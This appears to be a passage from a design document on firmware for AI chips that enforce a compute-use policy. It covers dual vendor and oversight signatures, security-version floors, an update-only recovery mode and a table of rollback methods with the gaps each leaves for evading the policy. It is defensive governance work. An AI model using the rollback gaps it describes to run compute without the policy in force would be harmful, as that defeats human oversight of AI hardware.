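On an AI chip, the main computing circuits would stay off while the limited firmware runs. The hardware should keep them off, since a bug in the limited firmware might otherwise let an owner compute with no policy in force. The firmware would accept a new image, check both signatures and the version, write the image to storage and restart.

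This mode is most useful when no earlier release is acceptable. If R3 rejected valid licences, the chip could stay in the limited mode, still able to install a corrected R3, without ever running R1. No older firmware would become loadable, and the vendor could not roll the chip back alone in the meantime, provided that the limited firmware required both signatures on whatever it installed. But the owner's chip would be idle until both parties had signed the repair.

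The limited firmware also needs a version number that meets the floor. A very high number would keep it usable however often the floor was raised, but nobody could block it if its update code turned out to accept images it should refuse. The signers could instead reissue it whenever they raised the security version.

### Choosing between the methods

On a chip that requires both signatures, all the vendor could do with a delay in raising the floor is bring back an old co-signed release that has a security hole, such as R3. On older chips that check only the vendor's signature, leaving the floor at 1 during the delay would also keep R1 and R2 available.

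| Method | Which older firmware stays loadable, and for how long | Could the vendor exploit the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise at the first start | None below the new version | No |
| Raise after a trial | Everything at or above the old floor, until the raise | Yes, with the holder's help, if the vendor decides when the trial ends |
| Lag one version behind | The previous version, until the owner starts a release at the next one | Yes, with the holder's help, by postponing the next version |
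| Keep two copies | Everything at or above the older copy's version, until the owner replaces that copy | Only if the holder keeps the old copy |
| Run provisionally, then commit | The committed release only, until the operator commits | Only if the holder does not commit |
| Sign a recovery image in advance | The old code under its new number, until the floor passes that number | Only if the old code has a hole |
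| Start in an update-only mode | None | No, if every update needs both signatures |

The signers can choose a different method for each release. A trial period is best for R6, which does not affect the policy. R5 already enforces the policy, so the oversight body can wait a month or more, and owners can return to R5 within a day if something goes wrong.

For R5, the floor should rise to 3 as soon as each chip has a working copy, because a trial would leave the hole open. The two parties could sign a fallback release at version 3 on the same day, consisting of R4 with only the licensing fix added. An owner whose jobs failed under R5 could install the fallback and keep working with the hole closed. If the fallback also failed, the chip could start in the update-only mode and wait for another repair.
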